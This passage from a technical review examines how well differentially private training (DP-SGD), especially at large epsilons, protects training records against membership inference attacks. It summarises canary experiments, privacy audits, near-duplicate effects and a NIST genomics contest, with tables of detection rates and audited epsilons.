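3. Attack one model with LiRA, using the other 63 as shadow models, and guess the membership of all 500 canaries. Repeat this for each model in turn.
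4. Pool the 32,000 guesses and calculate the error rates.

Half of the guesses are about absent canaries, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means 16 false positives out of 16,000. A single canary would give only 32 such guesses, far too few to measure a rate that low.

Pooling averages over the canaries, so the result matches the exposure of the most vulnerable record only if all the canaries are about equally exposed. The canaries also must not help the model learn one another. Five hundred pictures of boats on land would teach a model that boats can be on land, so none would stand out. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because they have no pattern to learn.

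### Heuristic defences and DP-SGD at similar accuracy

Aerni and colleagues used this method on five heuristic defences, which aim to stop realistic attacks but offer no proof of privacy. They then trained models with DP-SGD to similar accuracy, regardless of how large epsilon became. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They attacked ordinary images with standard LiRA, and for canaries they adapted both the attack and the type of canary to the defence.

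| Training method | How it works | Test accuracy | Ordinary images detected | Canaries detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | discourages confident predictions and randomises the reported confidences | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | keeps the training loss above a set level | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | imitates, for each image, only models that did not train on it | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
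| Data-free distillation | trains the final model on synthetic images | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | learns features without using labels | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | same idea, different algorithm | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DP-SGD, epsilon about 3,600 | | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, epsilon about 180 million | | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
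| DP-SGD, epsilon about 1.1 billion | | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Average rates hide most of the differences between these defenses. RelaxLoss and DP-SGD at an epsilon of 180 million both exposed 2.2% of ordinary images, but RelaxLoss exposed 74.1% of canaries and DP-SGD exposed 9.5%. Data-free distillation had a lower average rate than either but still exposed 72.2% of canaries.

At about 88% accuracy, DP-SGD exposed roughly a tenth as many canaries as HAMP, the best heuristic defence. At 91%, it exposed at least 5.5 times fewer than heuristic defences of similar accuracy. Guaranteeing detection rates of 2.7% and 9.5% for every record would require Gaussian noise with epsilons of about 5 and 8.6 (at a delta of 10⁻⁵). The measured protection was therefore similar to what a far smaller epsilon would guarantee, although only for these canaries and this attack.

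The training settings help explain the gap. At an epsilon of 3,600, the noise multiplier was 0.2 and the batch size 2,048. At an epsilon of 180 million, they were 0.00625 and 64. In both cases, the noise on the average gradient (the noise multiplier divided by the batch size) was about 0.0001 times the clipping limit in each coordinate. Epsilon was 50,000 times larger in the second case because it covers an attacker who watches every step. With so little noise on the sum of a small batch, that attacker could easily tell whether a record was in the batch. An attacker who sees only the finished model, after about 12,000 steps, has a much harder task.

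Protection fell sharply when Aerni and colleagues halved the noise and trained for 25 passes instead of 16 to gain another 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Detection rose from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA was both more accurate and less leaky than the resulting model, though neither would be suitable for sensitive data.

This may be unavoidable. Vitaly Feldman had earlier proved that when many kinds of example are rare, a classifier has to memorise some training labels to be as accurate as possible. Aerni and colleagues suggest that the last few points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 may depend on such memorisation, which would leave the memorised images open to attack. If so, memorisation could become necessary at a lower accuracy on a medical dataset with many one-off cases.

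The experiment may favour DP-SGD in two ways. First, the researchers designed new attacks for HAMP and self-supervised learning, but they knew of no attack on a finished DP-SGD model that beats LiRA. They did try three kinds of canary on DP-SGD (mislabelled images, images from another dataset and plain single-colour images) and reported the highest rate. Second, the training sets held almost 50,000 images, so the results do not show how well DP-SGD with a huge epsilon protects people in a small dataset.

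### How much of the protection comes from noise

DP-SGD clips gradients, adds noise and rules out batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers that rescales each image's features using the other images in the batch. Because batch normalisation mixes records together, clipping can't limit the effect of a single one. Developers usually switch to group normalisation, which handles each image separately. All of these changes can make the model fit its training data less closely, and a looser fit tends to weaken membership attacks whatever its cause.

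In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison that separates some of these effects. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and measured the attack's advantage on 24 vulnerable images. Here, advantage is twice the AUC's distance from 0.5, so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

| Training | Test accuracy | Advantage on vulnerable images |
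|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90% | 0.55 |
| Private architecture, no DP | 80% | 0.37 |
| Epsilon 64 | 68% | 0.31 |
| Epsilon 16 | 62% | 0.23 |
| Epsilon 8 | 57% | 0.21 |
| Epsilon 4 | 51% | 0.24 |
| Epsilon 1 | 30% | 0.27 |

About half of the fall in the attack's advantage between no defence and an epsilon of 8 came from switching to the private architecture, before any DP was added. That switch also lowered accuracy by 10 points, so the protection could be due to the architecture itself or to the poorer fit. Adding DP with a nominal epsilon of 64 lowered the advantage by only another 0.06 and accuracy by another 12 points.

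The apparent rise in advantage below an epsilon of 8 is probably chance. With Gaussian noise and a delta of 10⁻⁵, the advantage at an epsilon of 1 can't exceed about 0.15 for any record, but the measured value was 0.27. The measure ignores the direction of any difference, so random variation pushes it above zero. With 24 models per setting, half of them trained on a given image, guessing would produce an average of about 0.19. The models at an epsilon of 8 may therefore leak very little about these images, and the results can't be used to rank the smaller epsilons.

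The experiment by Liu and colleagues also understates how well private training can perform. The image classifier that Gomez and colleagues analysed reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same epsilon of 8, with a more elaborate and much longer training procedure. Liu and colleagues tried a shortened version of such a procedure, but accuracy stayed at 57% and the attacker's advantage did not fall.

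*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) tests the effect of noise more cleanly by keeping the architecture fixed, clipping all gradients at a length of 10 and varying only the noise multiplier σ. It uses two image datasets and two tabular ones, Location (places people have visited) and Purchase (shopping records). The table gives the detection rate of the best attack at a false-positive rate of 1%, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

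| Dataset | Clipping only | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.6% (76%) | 4.9% (72%) | 3.8% (71%) | 1.3% (54%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.3% (40%) | 2.8% (28%) | 2.4% (26%) | 1.2% (9%) |
| Location | 15.3% (66%) | 8.4% (65%) | 3.6% (56%) | 1.5% (7%) |
| Purchase | 2.1% (90%) | 1.7% (87%) | 1.6% (86%) | 1.2% (77%) |

Clipping alone left three of the four models clearly vulnerable, but the clipping limit of 10 was loose, ten times the one Aerni and colleagues used, and a tighter limit might protect more. On CIFAR-10, adding the smallest amount of noise cut detection by more than two-thirds and lowered accuracy by about 4 points, even though epsilon was over a million. The architecture was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the drop in detection. Poorer fit may explain part of it, especially on CIFAR-100, where the same noise lowered the model's accuracy by almost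 a third.

Location is the most relevant dataset for people with little data, because it has only about 2,500 training records. At σ = 1, epsilon was 8.9, a weak guarantee, and the model's accuracy fell from 66% to 7%. At σ = 0.1, epsilon was above 1,000 and accuracy was 56%, but the attack found only about a quarter as many members as it did with clipping alone. This is a good reason to add some noise even when a meaningful epsilon can't be achieved. However, these attack results are averages over all records, so they don't show the risk to the most vulnerable one.

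For σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, epsilon was 6.7. With Gaussian noise, that guarantee would allow an attacker to detect up to about 21% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, far above the measured 1.3%. Part of this gap is due to the data and the attacker's limited knowledge, and part could be due to imperfect attacks.

The choice of attack had some effect even here. Brännvall developed a version of LiRA called BaVarIA, which uses information from other records to stabilize the estimated widths of LiRA's bell curves. It usually did slightly better than the original. At σ = 1, however, a simpler attack called RMIA beat both on all four datasets. RMIA compares the model's loss on a record with the average over shadow models and needs no separate curves. It found between 1.2% and 1.5% of members, while LiRA found between 0.9% and 1.2%, about the 1% expected from guessing, so a study that used only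 LiRA would have missed the little leakage that remained.

### Near-duplicates and the patient behind the record

Changes to training other than DP can also hide a record. Liu and colleagues added eight slightly altered copies of each target image to the training data, all with the correct label. The attack's advantage on the vulnerable images fell from 0.55 to 0.11, lower than at any epsilon they tried, and accuracy stayed at 90%. The model already learns from the copies nearly everything it would learn from the original, so adding the original changes little.

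The copies themselves can still be detected, however. Across all 48 target images, an attack could tell whether related images were in the training data with an advantage of 0.60, even when the original was absent. If a patient has several similar scans, an attack on one may fail but still reveal that the others were used. Testing each scan separately could therefore greatly underestimate the patient's privacy risk.

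Near-duplicates can also cause an attack to label a record a member when it was not in the training data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on news articles and calibrated LiRA to a false-positive rate of 1%, using models trained without near-duplicates. When the training data contained near-duplicates of an absent article, the attack wrongly labelled that article a member 99.7% of the time. They conclude that the attack had detected the family of similar articles and could not show that a specific one was used.

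Copies with a wrong label raised the advantage on vulnerable images by 0.24. For SELENA, even a correctly labelled copy can be harmful. SELENA avoids querying a model on an image it trained on, but if one of two near-identical images is mislabelled, SELENA may query a model that trained on that image about the other one, and so pick up the wrong label. Aerni and colleagues detected 52.7% of SELENA's canaries this way. The near-duplicate was in the training data only half the time, and when they always included it, detection rose to 99.7%.

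An unusual patient is unlikely to have near-duplicates among other patients, so the patients this kind of protection would help most tend not to have it.

### Image generators trained on 1,000 photographs

Some experiments have found no detectable leakage, even at an epsilon of 10. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) attacked diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. The attack adds different random noise to several copies of a photograph and has the model predict the noise in each. It combines the size of the predictions and how much they change with the added noise. The second measure helps identify photographs that the model handles well only because the training data contained many similar ones. The attack needs no shadow models and can work with as few as two queries.

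The researchers trained four models on 1,000 photographs of celebrities, each for 500 passes over the data. One was trained without DP, and the others with epsilons of 1, 4 and 10. No person appeared in both the training photographs and the comparison set. The table gives results for the new attack.

| Training | AUC | Members detected at a false-positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No DP | 0.869 | 22.4% |
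| Epsilon 10 | 0.529 | 0.8% |
| Epsilon 4 | 0.515 | 1.2% |
| Epsilon 1 | 0.517 | 0.4% |

Four older attacks did no better against the private models. The highest detection rate for any attack at any epsilon was 1.8%, or nine of the 500 training photographs tested. Detection rates did not fall steadily as epsilon decreased, probably because there was too little leakage left to measure.

Do and Alabi regard this as evidence that DP-SGD is a complete defence for diffusion models, but the private models may have learned very little. Their main models for small images have about 35 million parameters. If the model in this experiment had a similar number, the noise needed for an epsilon of 10 with 1,000 photographs would be about three times as long as the longest possible average gradient, even if training took only one step. Their comparison can't rule out that the private models learned little,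 because it covers attack rates and not image quality, and a model that generates only noise would also pass.

The attacks also used one threshold for all photographs, a weakness that LiRA was designed to fix. At an epsilon of 10, the Gaussian limit still allows a detection rate of up to 37% at this false-positive rate, so one photograph could be much more exposed than the average.

### Synthetic text and uneven protection

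A hospital might publish synthetic records instead of a model. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, examined whether DP protects unusual records as well as ordinary ones when synthetic text is released. Their epsilons ranged from 0.5 to 4, so none of the guarantees was weak, but how the protection was distributed across records is still relevant. The four datasets included 604 hospital discharge summaries and about 5,100 social-media posts about drug side effects.

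Each trial generated synthetic text from data that either contained a target record or did not. The attacker compared the target with the synthetic text using 32 scores, such as phrase overlap and similarity of meaning. Some targets were outliers, some had rare combinations of labels, and others were chosen at random as a control.

Without DP, synthetic text from a fine-tuned language model revealed a lot about which records were in the training data. On three of the datasets, the best membership score for outliers had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 and identified 34% to 61% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. An attacker who had only the synthetic text did almost as well as one who could also run the generator. With DP, the average AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.59.

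DP removed less of the leakage from high-risk records than from random ones. Without DP, outliers were hardly easier to detect than random records, but with DP they were easier to detect at every epsilon tested. Sun and colleagues confirmed this difference by scoring both groups against the same non-members. They also found that under DP, the most exposed tenth of records accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage, and in one case for 72%.

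Some of that remaining leakage is probably an artefact. The reported figures use whichever of the 32 scores worked best in hindsight, and they come from only 100 synthetic datasets per setting. On a set of financial news texts, the attack detected 16% of members at an epsilon of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 5%. At those values, DP limits detection to 8.2%, or to 13.6% if the target replaces another record, as it does in these trials. Unless the software failed to deliver its stated epsilon, part of the 16% must be due to chance or to picking the best score.

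The concentration is also hard to interpret. If the records' vulnerability scores were only normally distributed noise, the top tenth would account for 26% of the total size of the scores, or 44% if only positive scores counted. A share of 40% is therefore weak evidence that a few people carry most of the risk. The records in the top tenth also changed from one synthetic dataset to the next, and no feature of a record predicted whether it would be among them. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the risk depends on how the text was generated. Either way, a hospital could not reliably identify the patients at risk beforehand by looking for unusual records.

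### What a failed attack leaves open

Experiments have not always shown that a large epsilon helps in practice. In *Stolen Memories* (2019), Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson attacked neural networks by examining their internal parameters. They warned that at an epsilon of 16, their attack could be nearly as accurate as it was on an unprotected model. Their result does not directly contradict the later ones, because they measured accuracy, which is a poor measure of detection at a low false-positive rate. But it shows that the benefit of a large epsilon can vary with the model, the data and what the attacker can see. Aerni and colleagues, by contrast, gave their attacker only the outputs of the finished DP-SGD models.

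The failure of one attack doesn't show that a better one would also fail. For example, standard LiRA found only 2.1% of ordinary images when used against HAMP, which hides the confidences that LiRA relies on. Aerni and colleagues then tried an attack that uses only the predicted class, checking whether the model correctly classifies 18 shifted or mirrored versions of an image. This attack found almost three times as many members. Based on standard LiRA alone, HAMP would have seemed about as private as DP-SGD at an epsilon of 180 million.

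Even for a fixed attack, a small number of trials gives little evidence about one person. Suppose a clinic trains 64 models, half of them with one patient's record, and the attack never detects the patient. After 32 failures, the true detection rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% would take thousands more models.

A successful attack is more conclusive than a failed one, because it shows that the model leaks at least as much as the attack revealed. Auditors plant records in the training data and calculate a lower bound on epsilon from how well an attack detects them.

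If someone invents a much better attack, the Gaussian limit for a weak guarantee, such as an epsilon of 8, will still hold. With a nominal guarantee, such as an epsilon of 3,600, the proof gives no useful limit, and the only evidence of protection is that the attacks tried so far have mostly failed.

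## Audits that plant a worst-case record

Researchers use audits to test whether DP-SGD leaks much less than its epsilon allows, which would make a weak guarantee stronger than it looks. In the worst case, DP-SGD leaks nearly as much as its epsilon allows, even if the attacker sees only the final model. With ordinary data and an ordinary starting model, measured leakage is usually much lower, but nobody has proved that it has to be.

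### How an audit works

An audit usually has five steps.

1. Choose a dataset and a canary, such as a blank or mislabelled image.
2. Train several hundred models on the dataset alone and as many on the dataset plus the canary, with fresh noise each time.
3. Score each model by how well it fits the canary, guess "member" when the score exceeds a threshold, and count the errors.
4. Put confidence limits on the true error rates, because a few hundred models give only rough estimates.
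5. Find the smallest epsilon that permits these error rates. Rearranging the DP inequality gives ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR), with the lower limit for the true-positive rate and the upper limit for the false-positive rate.

Suppose an auditor trains 200 models with the canary and 200 without it. The attack flags 100 of the models trained with the canary and none of the others. With 95% confidence, the true-positive rate is at least 43% and the false-positive rate is at most 1.8%, so epsilon is at least 3.2.

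The number of models limits how high a lower bound on epsilon the audit can establish. Even a perfect attack on these 400 models could only show that epsilon is at least 4.0. Showing that it is at least 8 would take about 11,000 models of each kind.

### Two statistical shortcuts

Auditors often avoid this limit by assuming that the algorithm has a Gaussian trade-off curve. Under this assumption, the same error rates in the example imply a μ of at least 1.91, which corresponds to an epsilon above 9 instead of 3.2. The assumption can fail when training batches are sampled at random, and Modi and colleagues prove that it can also fail when the attacker sees only the final model.

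Many auditors also try every threshold and report the one that gives the highest epsilon, without allowing for the chance that it was lucky. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated audits of an algorithm whose true epsilon they knew. The lower limit on epsilon should have exceeded the true value in at most 5% of audits, but it did so in up to 9% with 1,000 scores of each kind and up to 19.4% with 10,000.

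An auditor can avoid this bias by choosing the threshold on some of the models and measuring the error rates on the rest. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest a variant as a default. It splits the scores into five parts, chooses a threshold on each part in turn, and tests it on the other four at a stricter confidence level. It then reports the highest of the five results. The valid methods they tried were wrong in fewer than 0.5% of simulated audits, so these methods are more cautious than necessary and can understate the leakage.

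Using both shortcuts, Modi and colleagues report a lower bound on epsilon of 3.71 for a digit classifier with a stated epsilon of 10. The bound falls to 1.58 when half the models are set aside to choose the threshold, and to 0.18 when the Gaussian assumption is also dropped.

### Audits that come close to the stated epsilon

The standard proof for DP-SGD holds even if the attacker sees the model after every step and chooses the starting weights, the other training data and the canary's gradient at each step, provided that clipping limits each gradient's length. Audits differ in how many of these powers they give the attacker.

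In 2021, Milad Nasr and others matched the stated epsilon in an audit that gave the attacker extensive powers. According to *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024), the attacker controlled the dataset, the order of the batches and the training settings, and saw every intermediate model. The dataset held only the planted record, and the learning rate was zero for any batch without it, so nothing obscured the record's effect.

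In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) measured privacy leakage close to the stated epsilon on ordinary datasets. Their attacker still saw every update and supplied the canary's gradient directly. Each training step therefore provided separate evidence, so the audit needed only two training runs instead of the thousands needed by earlier audits. The method also found bugs in private training software that earlier audits had missed.

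Releasing only the final model, as most developers do, can improve privacy less than expected. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) tested this with an attacker who could not see the model's internal parameters, but with starting weights specially chosen to make the canary easier to detect. At a stated epsilon of 10, the audit measured an epsilon of 6.48 on the full MNIST dataset and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. With only 1,000 training records, it measured 7.21 and 6.95. This is a concern for people with little data because they often start from weights that somebody else trained, although the weights of an ordinary pretrained model are not chosen to increase leakage.

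Cebere and colleagues also hid the intermediate models, but their attacker could insert a gradient during training and read the final weights. The attacker puts the gradient's whole permitted length into one parameter, then checks how far that parameter has moved by the end of training. In a large network, the real records' gradients are spread over so many parameters that they barely affect the chosen one. They affect it more in a network with only 68 parameters, so the attacker first simulates training to find the parameter that moves least.

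Dorseuil and colleagues reproduced an experiment from each of these three papers and recalculated the results without the threshold bias. All the figures still use the Gaussian assumption.

| Audit | Attacker sees | Special conditions | Stated epsilon | Original method | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Every update | Crafted gradients | 8 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Final model | Crafted starting weights | 10 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
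| Cebere and colleagues | Final model | Crafted gradients at every step | 8 | 7.1 | 6.6 |

The correction matters most for strong guarantees. At a stated epsilon of 1, it reduced the result for the first audit from 0.54 to 0.04. For the weak guarantees in the table, the corrected values are still between two-thirds and just over four-fifths of the stated ones. With Gaussian noise, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can detect the canary in 4.7% of runs at an epsilon of 6.6 and in 7.8% at an epsilon of 8. The corrected result for the last audit was 18.9 at a stated epsilon of 24, so a large epsilon isn't necessarily a loose bound.

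### How often training uses the record

Cebere and colleagues' audit results matched the stated epsilon when they inserted the crafted gradient at every step. When they inserted it at every fifth or twenty-fifth step, the results fell well below the stated epsilon, because the steps in between added noise that helped hide the gradient.

To see whether a stronger attacker could close the gap, the researchers studied a simplified model with one parameter, in which the canary affects only the first step and the attacker also chooses how the other records behave. If the parameter ends the first step above a certain value, the other records push it up at every later step, and otherwise they push it down. The parameter's final value then preserves the evidence from the first step. With large batches, the pushes overwhelm the noise, and hiding the intermediate models gives no extra privacy. When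 the batch is small relative to the noise, some of the evidence is lost, but the leakage levels off above zero however long training continues.

This matters for a team with so little data that every batch contains the whole dataset. When training uses every record at every step, hiding the intermediate models provably cannot improve the worst-case guarantee.

A real patient's record is unlikely to behave like a crafted gradient, because its gradient changes direction during training and often falls below the clipping limit. But Shanglun Feng and Florian Tramèr, whose work Cebere and colleagues cite, designed a network and starting weights that make a chosen input produce nearly the same gradient pattern throughout training. A hospital that fine-tunes a model from an untrusted supplier could be attacked this way.

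### Lower leakage with ordinary data

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, offer a more optimistic estimate for developers who release only the final model. They assume that each record's gradient stays the same throughout training. The final model is then just a sum of gradients and noise. If training has *T* steps and uses each record with probability *q* at each step, the attacker has to tell whether a single number came from

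Binomial(*T*, *q*) + N(0, σ²*T*) or N(0, σ²*T*).

The binomial term counts how many times training used the canary, and the other term is the accumulated noise.

The hospital with 10,000 scans trains for 10,000 steps in batches of 25, with σ = 0.5, and the standard calculation gave it an epsilon of 12. Training uses each scan about 25 times, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 50, so μ is about 0.5 and the estimated epsilon is about 2.1. For the hospital with 1,000 scans that puts all of them in every batch, epsilon stays at about 33 because the two calculations agree for full-batch training.

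Steinke and colleagues compared their estimate with audits of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and of Gemma 2, a Google language model they fine-tuned on conversations.

| Task | Batch size | Standard epsilon | Estimated epsilon | Audited epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Images | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Images | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Conversations | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
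| Conversations | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Conversations | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches raised the standard epsilon considerably but hardly changed the audited leakage or the models' performance. This is encouraging for teams whose computers can't handle large batches, since part of their large epsilon may come from the assumption that the attacker sees every update.

However, the true epsilon can exceed the estimate. In an example they call highly artificial, Steinke and colleagues constructed a dataset and model in which the other records make the parameters store the history of training. An attacker could then recover every step from the final model, and the audit reached the full standard epsilon. With a milder change, adding a common penalty on large parameters, the true epsilon was 2.27 and the estimate was 2.22.

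### Filtering out the most exposed records

Modi and colleagues changed DP-SGD so that planted records would leak less, without invalidating its privacy proof. After each pass over the data, their method scores every record by the largest entry in its gradient, then permanently stops training on the records with the highest scores in each class. A mislabelled or strange image tends to produce large gradients, so the method often removes it before the model memorises it.

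Removing the highest-scoring record does not change epsilon here, although removing records on the basis of private data would normally weaken the privacy guarantee. A record's score depends only on the record itself and the current model, which DP already protects. Suppose two datasets have the scores 9, 7, 4, 2 and 7, 4, 2. Removing the highest from each leaves 7, 4, 2 and 4, 2, so the datasets still differ by one record and the usual proof applies at every later step.

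At a stated epsilon of 10, a blank canary in MNIST gave an audited epsilon of 3.71 without the filter and 0 with it. For another type of canary, designed to stand out from the rest of the data, the audited epsilon fell from 2.93 to 0 on CIFAR-10. The filter was less effective for mislabelled digits, where the audited epsilon fell from 2.45 to 0.69. Test accuracy usually dropped by about a percentage point or less, but at an epsilon of 10 it fell from 87.7% to 83.1% on a set of shopping records.

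The near-zero results do not prove that the filtered method is private, because Modi and colleagues write that either its true epsilon is smaller than the theory predicts or auditors need better tests. They tried to design an image that would escape the filter, but the filter removed every version well before training ended. They succeeded with crafted gradients, using 500 canaries that pushed the model one way and 600 weaker ones that pushed it back. Without the filter, the two sets cancelled out and the audited group epsilon was 4.4. With the filter, the stronger canaries were removed and no longer offset the weaker ones, so the group epsilon rose to 27.3. Attempts to reproduce this with ordinary inputs failed.

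The filter removed 8.3% of the training data from MNIST, 10% from CIFAR-10 and 6.5% from the shopping records. All three datasets have at least 50,000 records, so they can spare some of them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the filter removed five records per class after every pass. At that rate, a diagnosis with 200 patient records would have none left after 40 passes. A hospital could remove fewer records, but even 10% of a small class may include the only examples of an unusual form of the disease.

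The filter removes a larger share of examples from minority groups. In a test with coloured digits, where one colour was rare within each class, the filter removed every example of the rare colour when it made up 0.5% of the class. When the rare colour made up 5%, the filter removed between a fifth and just over a quarter of its examples, compared with less than 1% of the majority. Without the filter, a canary from the minority was also easier to detect, with an audited epsilon of 1.15 compared with 0.04 for one from the majority. The filter therefore protects unusual patients partly by preventing the model from learning about them.

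### The cost of an audit

Each of these audits used 400 models, and Modi and colleagues ran between 5 and 20 high-end graphics processors for 5 to 30 hours at a time. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues (2026) trained 2,500 models per audit, and when each batch was a small share of the data, the measured leakage was still rising as they added the last of them. A team that trains only the final layer of a pretrained model might be able to train that many, but a team that trains a large network probably could not.

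Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proposed a method that takes less compute. The auditor flips a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it, then trains one model. The auditor guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and can skip those in between. Epsilon limits how often such guesses can be right, so a high success rate implies a large epsilon.

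The method needs many canaries to show that epsilon is large, because an epsilon of 8 already allows an attacker to guess correctly almost 100% of the time. With delta at zero, 100 correct guesses in a row would show with 95% confidence only that epsilon is at least 3.5. Showing that it is at least 8 would take about 8,900 correct guesses in a row. When Dorseuil and colleagues reproduced an audit with 5,000 canaries and a stated epsilon of 8, the original method gave a lower bound of 3.6 and the corrected one gave 3.1. Using the whole trade-off curve raised the corrected result to 4.4. The attacker saw every update in both cases.

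A small dataset has room for only a few canaries. If a clinic with 500 patients prepared 50 and correctly guessed whether each was used in training, it could only show that epsilon is at least 2.8. About 25 of them would enter the training data, where mislabelled records could damage the model.

### Adding a record versus replacing one

The epsilons in these audits limit how much a model reveals about whether a record was in the training data. Sometimes an attacker already knows that a patient took part and wants to learn the diagnosis. The attacker then has to distinguish two datasets that differ only in that patient's label, which means one record has been replaced with another.

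Replacing a record can change the training result twice as much as adding one. If the old and new records push the model in opposite directions, each as far as clipping allows, they differ by twice the clipping limit. With full batches, this doubles μ, just as a second image from the same patient does. At a delta of 10⁻⁵, a guarantee with an epsilon of 8 for adding or removing a record then has an epsilon of about 19 for replacing one.

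Pradhan and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, then tested whether an attacker could tell which of two records the model had trained on. When each batch contained a large share of the data, the measured leakage exceeded the epsilon for adding or removing a record, even if the attacker could change only one picture or its label. The leakage stayed within the epsilon for replacing a record, so it did not violate DP-SGD's guarantee. For a network trained from scratch on 50,000 shopping records, leakage exceeded the add-or-remove epsilon only when the attacker used crafted gradients.

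Common software such as Opacus reports the epsilon for adding or removing a record. A hospital that publishes its list of trial participants but keeps their diagnoses secret should instead calculate the epsilon for replacing a record.

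## Tests on small datasets

Only a few experiments have attacked models trained on small datasets with a large epsilon. In the experiment with the most reliable measurements, an epsilon of 8 cut the share of training images that an attack could detect from 82% to 1%, but the model also lost more than a third of its accuracy. A public contest with genetic data suggests that even an epsilon of 200 may help, but it involved too few records to confirm this.

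### The NIST genomics challenge

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) invited the public to attack models that predicted soybean seed-coat colour from genes. The models used federated learning, in which several data holders, called clients, train a shared model by sending updates to a central server without sharing their records. Each record listed 125,767 gene variants. Some clients had only about 50 records and others about 200, according to NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026). A hospital system may similarly have only 50 or 100 patients with a given condition.

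Contestants played a dishonest server that could query the models of four clients. For each client, they had 23 to 95 candidate records, some of which were members, and 20 to 83 known non-members. They also had the full membership list of one client, which colluded with the server in the scenario. They had to say which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 further records.

Each client's model came in three versions: one without DP and two with DP, at epsilons of 200 and 10 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. NIST chose epsilon to keep the models useful, as people with little data often do. It wanted every model except the smallest client's to classify at least 70% of its own training data correctly. This required an epsilon of at least 5 for the simplest soybean tasks and at least 20 for a harder task with dog genes.

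*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that scored highest against the first two versions. Bertoli had too few records to train shadow models, so he or she trained seven simpler classifiers to distinguish candidate records from known non-members using the target model's predictions. A final classifier, trained on the colluding client's membership list, combined the seven scores with the target model's loss on the record.

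Bertoli also tested a simplified LiRA, which compares the loss on a record with the spread of losses on known non-members. It uses no shadow models, so it can't adjust for how easy each record is. The table compares both attacks and gives detection rates for the colluding client, which had 13 members and 103 non-members.

| | No DP | Epsilon 200 | Epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest records assigned correctly by the combined attack | 53% (39 of 73) | 38% (28 of 73) | 25% (18 of 73) |
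| Members found by the combined attack, false-positive rate up to 1% | 46% (6 of 13) | 31% (4 of 13) | 0% |
| Members found by the simplified LiRA, false-positive rate up to 1% | 92% (12 of 13) | 0% | 0% |
| Model accuracy in a separate simulation | about 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

Random assignment would get about 26% of the contest records right, so the combined attack did no better than chance at an epsilon of 10.

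Without DP, the simplified LiRA found twice as many members as the combined attack, but at an epsilon of 200 it found none. Someone who tested only with LiRA because it was the stronger attack on the unprotected model would have concluded that an epsilon of 200 gave complete protection. Bertoli's explanation is that noise blurs the loss, which is LiRA's only evidence, while the combined attack's seven classifiers make partly different errors and so together preserve some of the signal.

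The other seven entries in Bertoli's comparison averaged about 20% accuracy at all three privacy levels. If the contest had received only those entries, DP would have seemed to make no difference, because the attacks failed against the unprotected models too.

The accuracy figures and the attack results come from different models. Contestants attacked models that each client had trained alone for 100 passes over its data, which encourages overfitting and helps the attacker. To measure accuracy, Bertoli simulated 50 rounds of federated training with the data spread evenly across the clients. At an epsilon of 200, accuracy was 83% to 85% with one or five passes per round and 80% with twenty. At an epsilon of 10, the model failed to learn reliably with any of these settings. Bertoli expects larger losses in accuracy when clients' data differ, as they usually do.

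### What 13 members can show

With only 13 members, each detection changes the true-positive rate by almost 8 percentage points. The exact 95% confidence interval is 9% to 61% for 4 of 13 and 0% to 25% for 0 of 13. Chance could therefore easily explain the combined attack's fall from 6 detections to 4, but not LiRA's fall from 12 to none.

The combined attack's advantage over LiRA at an epsilon of 200 is also uncertain. The combined attack found four members that LiRA missed and missed none that LiRA found. If the two attacks were equally good, all four differences would favour the same attack one time in eight. Testing with several attacks is still sensible, but this result is weak evidence for it.

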